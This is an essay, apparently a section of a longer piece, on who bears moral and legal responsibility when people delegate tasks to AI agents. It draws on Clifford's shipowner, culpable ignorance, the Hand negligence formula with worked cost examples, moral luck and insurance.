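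Matthias's own example of a Mars vehicle makes Königs's point easier to accept. A technician on Earth steers the vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents. If people can accept that answer when a human steers the vehicle, it is not obvious why it becomes intolerable when software steers carefully and fails.

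John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), accepting that responsibility gaps may exist and arguing that some are welcome. Sometimes every option does serious wrong to someone, as when a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients who will die without it. Making such a choice can be a terrible burden, and Danaher thinks this is partly why it can be reasonable to hand the choice to a machine.

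His argument covers few of the cases in which people now use agents. Neither deleting a customer's database nor citing an invented court decision is a tragic choice between two evils. Even in the hospital, someone has to decide in advance, away from the bedside, which facts about the patients the software should consider. Organisations will also be tempted to call a choice tragic when it is merely unpopular.

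Together, the replies make a strong case that responsibility does not pass to the machine with the work, and that the people who chose to use it usually remain responsible for that choice. They do not show that someone is always to blame. If the head of refunds took every reasonable step and the agent still paid a fraudster, she should explain what happened and her company should probably bear the loss. She has done nothing to deserve blame, which leaves a small and familiar gap in culpability.

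### The shipowner who talked himself into it

If responsibility rests largely on the decision to delegate, we need to know when that decision is wrong. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an emigrant ship to sea. The ship was old, not especially well built and often in need of repairs. People had suggested that it might not be seaworthy, and he considered an expensive overhaul. But he persuaded himself that it had survived many voyages and storms, that Providence would protect the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to doubt the builders. He watched the ship leave without worry and collected the insurance money when it sank.

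Clifford says the shipowner was guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe. He had no right to believe it on the evidence he had, because he had reached the belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them.

People who delegate to agents can easily reason as the shipowner did. A manager may point to 50 batches completed without a problem and to the supplier's good reputation. But an agent with a 1 per cent chance of disaster on each batch would still complete 50 batches safely about 60 per cent of the time, so the record is weak evidence that the risk is lower than that. A supplier may also replace the model behind the agent, and then part of the record is about a different model.

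The comparison is imperfect, because the shipowner could have had his ship inspected, whereas someone who delegates to an agent may have no practical way to check its work. Patients cannot check a surgeon's work either, but nobody thinks they are wrong to agree to an operation. They have indirect evidence, because other people have examined and licensed the surgeon, and the surgeon will have to answer for a mistake. An agent cannot answer for its mistakes, but independent tests can provide evidence of its competence. Delegating to an agent that one cannot check personally is therefore not always a fault, but it is one when nobody has checked the agent adequately and the delegator acts as though somebody had.

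It is sometimes reasonable to use a machine even though no human can check it. Matthias discusses software that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm every result would defeat the software's purpose, because the clinic has no expert. If the alternative is no diagnosis, using the software may be the more careful choice, provided the clinic tells patients about the software's limits and seeks a second test before any dangerous treatment.

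Clifford also considers the objection that the shipowner's fault lay in what he did, not in what he believed. A man could be certain his ship was sound and still feel obliged to have it examined before risking so many lives. Clifford replies that belief and action are hard to separate, because someone already convinced is unlikely to investigate fairly. But the objection still contains good practical advice for a manager, who can keep a backup while still trusting her agent.

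Unlike the lost ship, agents often leave a detailed record. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from an American military education centre, argues that such a record "does not absolve a commander of responsibility" but provides the evidence needed to hold one to account. It argues that the ethical problem is whether the system is predictable enough. A log helps with predictability only if someone studies it before the next task.

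### When the first mistake looks innocent

The shipowner suppressed his doubts, but many people who delegate never have any, because long before anything went wrong they made a decision that left them ignorant. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) analyses such cases. In one, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages the child's eyes. He did not know of the danger, but would have if he had read a recent issue of his medical journal. Failing to read it was the benighting act, the one that left him ignorant, and giving the oxygen was the unwitting wrong that resulted.

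Himmelreich explains how a commander could be responsible even for a particular bombing under theories of this kind, which do not require control over the harm itself. The commander did not control which target the weapon selected, but did control an earlier decision to which the bombing can be traced.

But the earlier decision may seem too innocent to justify so much blame. Suppose a busy clerk clicks "always allow" when an agent asks to edit a file, because it saves him ten seconds. Nine months later, the agent uses the same permission to erase the firm's customer records. The click was at most slightly careless, and thousands of people do the same every day without harm. It seems wrong to blame him as heavily as someone who knowingly let an agent erase the records.

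One answer is that the clerk deserves blame only for his small carelessness, however large the loss. Another is that the blame can grow with the harm, but only as far as he could have foreseen harm of that kind when he clicked. If the screen read "this lets the agent delete files permanently", he had the warning he needed. If it read only "continue?", his choice was close to innocent, and the screen's designer deserves more blame. The second answer is better because it distinguishes these two cases, even though the clerk made the same click in both.

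There may also be no single decision that caused the ignorance. A manager might check every payment in January, half of them in March and none by June, with each reduction seeming reasonable because the results had been good so far. It then makes more sense to judge the whole pattern than to look for one blameworthy decision, and to ask whether she or her employer ever set a minimum level of checking. A careful employer knows that people gradually check less, even if the manager does not notice that she is doing so.

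### What a precaution is worth

Courts use a rougher test of whether someone took enough care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

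Suppose a firm wants an agent to move its customer records to a new system. There is a 1 per cent chance that the agent will destroy them, which would cost the firm 500,000 euros, and a 2,000-euro precaution would prevent that loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × 500,000, or 5,000 euros, which is more than the precaution costs, so skipping it would be negligent. The precaution would be worth its price unless the chance of losing the records fell below 0.4 per cent.

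The probability of a disaster is hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that it was below 0.4 per cent, the firm would need to see about 750 similar tasks in a row without one. Fifty clean results are too few to justify saving the 2,000 euros. Clifford's complaint about the shipowner was also that he had too little evidence for his belief, and here the shortfall can be calculated.

If the firm can't check the agent's work in time, it can still make a mistake less likely or less harmful. In this example, a backup reduces the loss from destroyed records to 50,000 euros, because the firm can restore most of them, but it doesn't make their destruction less likely. Restricting the agent's access halves the chance of destruction. Moving the records by hand costs 8,000 euros more than using the agent, and for simplicity we assume it carries no risk.

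| What the firm does | Cost in euros | Expected loss in euros | Total in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates with no precaution | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Delegates with restricted access | 1,000 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| Delegates with a backup | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Does not delegate | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |

The backup is the best choice here, and with one in place the firm would not be negligent in using the agent. But suppose the records are irreplaceable, losing them would cost 5 million euros, and neither a backup nor restricted access would help. The expected loss is then 50,000 euros, so the careful choice is to spend the extra 8,000 euros and not delegate.

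The formula also depends on counting everyone's losses. If 90 per cent of the 500,000 euros would fall on customers, the firm's own expected loss is only 500 euros, and a firm that considered only its own losses would skip the backup. Hand's test includes the customers' losses, as any moral version of it should. PocketOS's clients bore such losses without having any say in the backups.

Some harms are hard to put a price on, even when the firm counts correctly. Few people would accept that a shipowner may skip repairs whenever they cost more than the value of the passengers' lives multiplied by the chance of sinking, particularly if he does not tell the passengers. The formula is most useful for financial losses and as a minimum standard, since a firm has no good excuse for failing to take a precaution that costs less than half the expected loss.

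### Two firms, one disaster

Suppose two firms give the same agent the same task, and neither makes a backup. One loses its customers' records, and the other does not. Both took a risk with an expected cost of 5,000 euros to save 2,000. The only difference is what philosophers call resultant moral luck, or luck in how one's actions turn out.

Clifford thought the outcome made no difference to guilt. In a second version of his story, the ship is sound after all and completes this voyage and many others. He says the owner is just as guilty, because an act is right or wrong once it is done. Himmelreich's account can support the same conclusion, because each firm controlled whether it took the risk but not whether the agent would destroy the records.

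As a compromise, the philosopher Susan Wolf argues that outsiders should blame both firms equally, but that the person whose decision led to the disaster should feel a special connection to it and be readier to make amends. It would be strange for the unlucky manager to tell her customers that she felt no worse than the manager of the other firm. Wolf's view explains why, without implying that the unlucky manager was more careless.

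A negligence claim requires damage, so one of the two firms may owe its customers 500,000 euros while the other owes nothing. This difference is easier to defend as compensation than as punishment, since the customers lost something through somebody's carelessness. But it is a poor guide to which firm needs to change its habits.

Insurance can reduce the role of luck. According to Nyholm, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that all users of self-driving cars create similar risks, so it would be unfair to hold only the unlucky ones responsible. They propose spreading the cost through compulsory insurance or a tax. If 100 firms each took the same 1 per cent risk, a premium of 5,000 euros from each would cover the one disaster expected on average. Nyholm notes, following Danaher, that victims may still want someone to be punished.

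A flat premium would also charge careful and careless firms the same. An insurer could instead charge, before adding its own costs, 5,000 euros to a firm without a backup and 500 to a firm with one. The firm without a backup would then pay for its carelessness every year, even when nothing went wrong.
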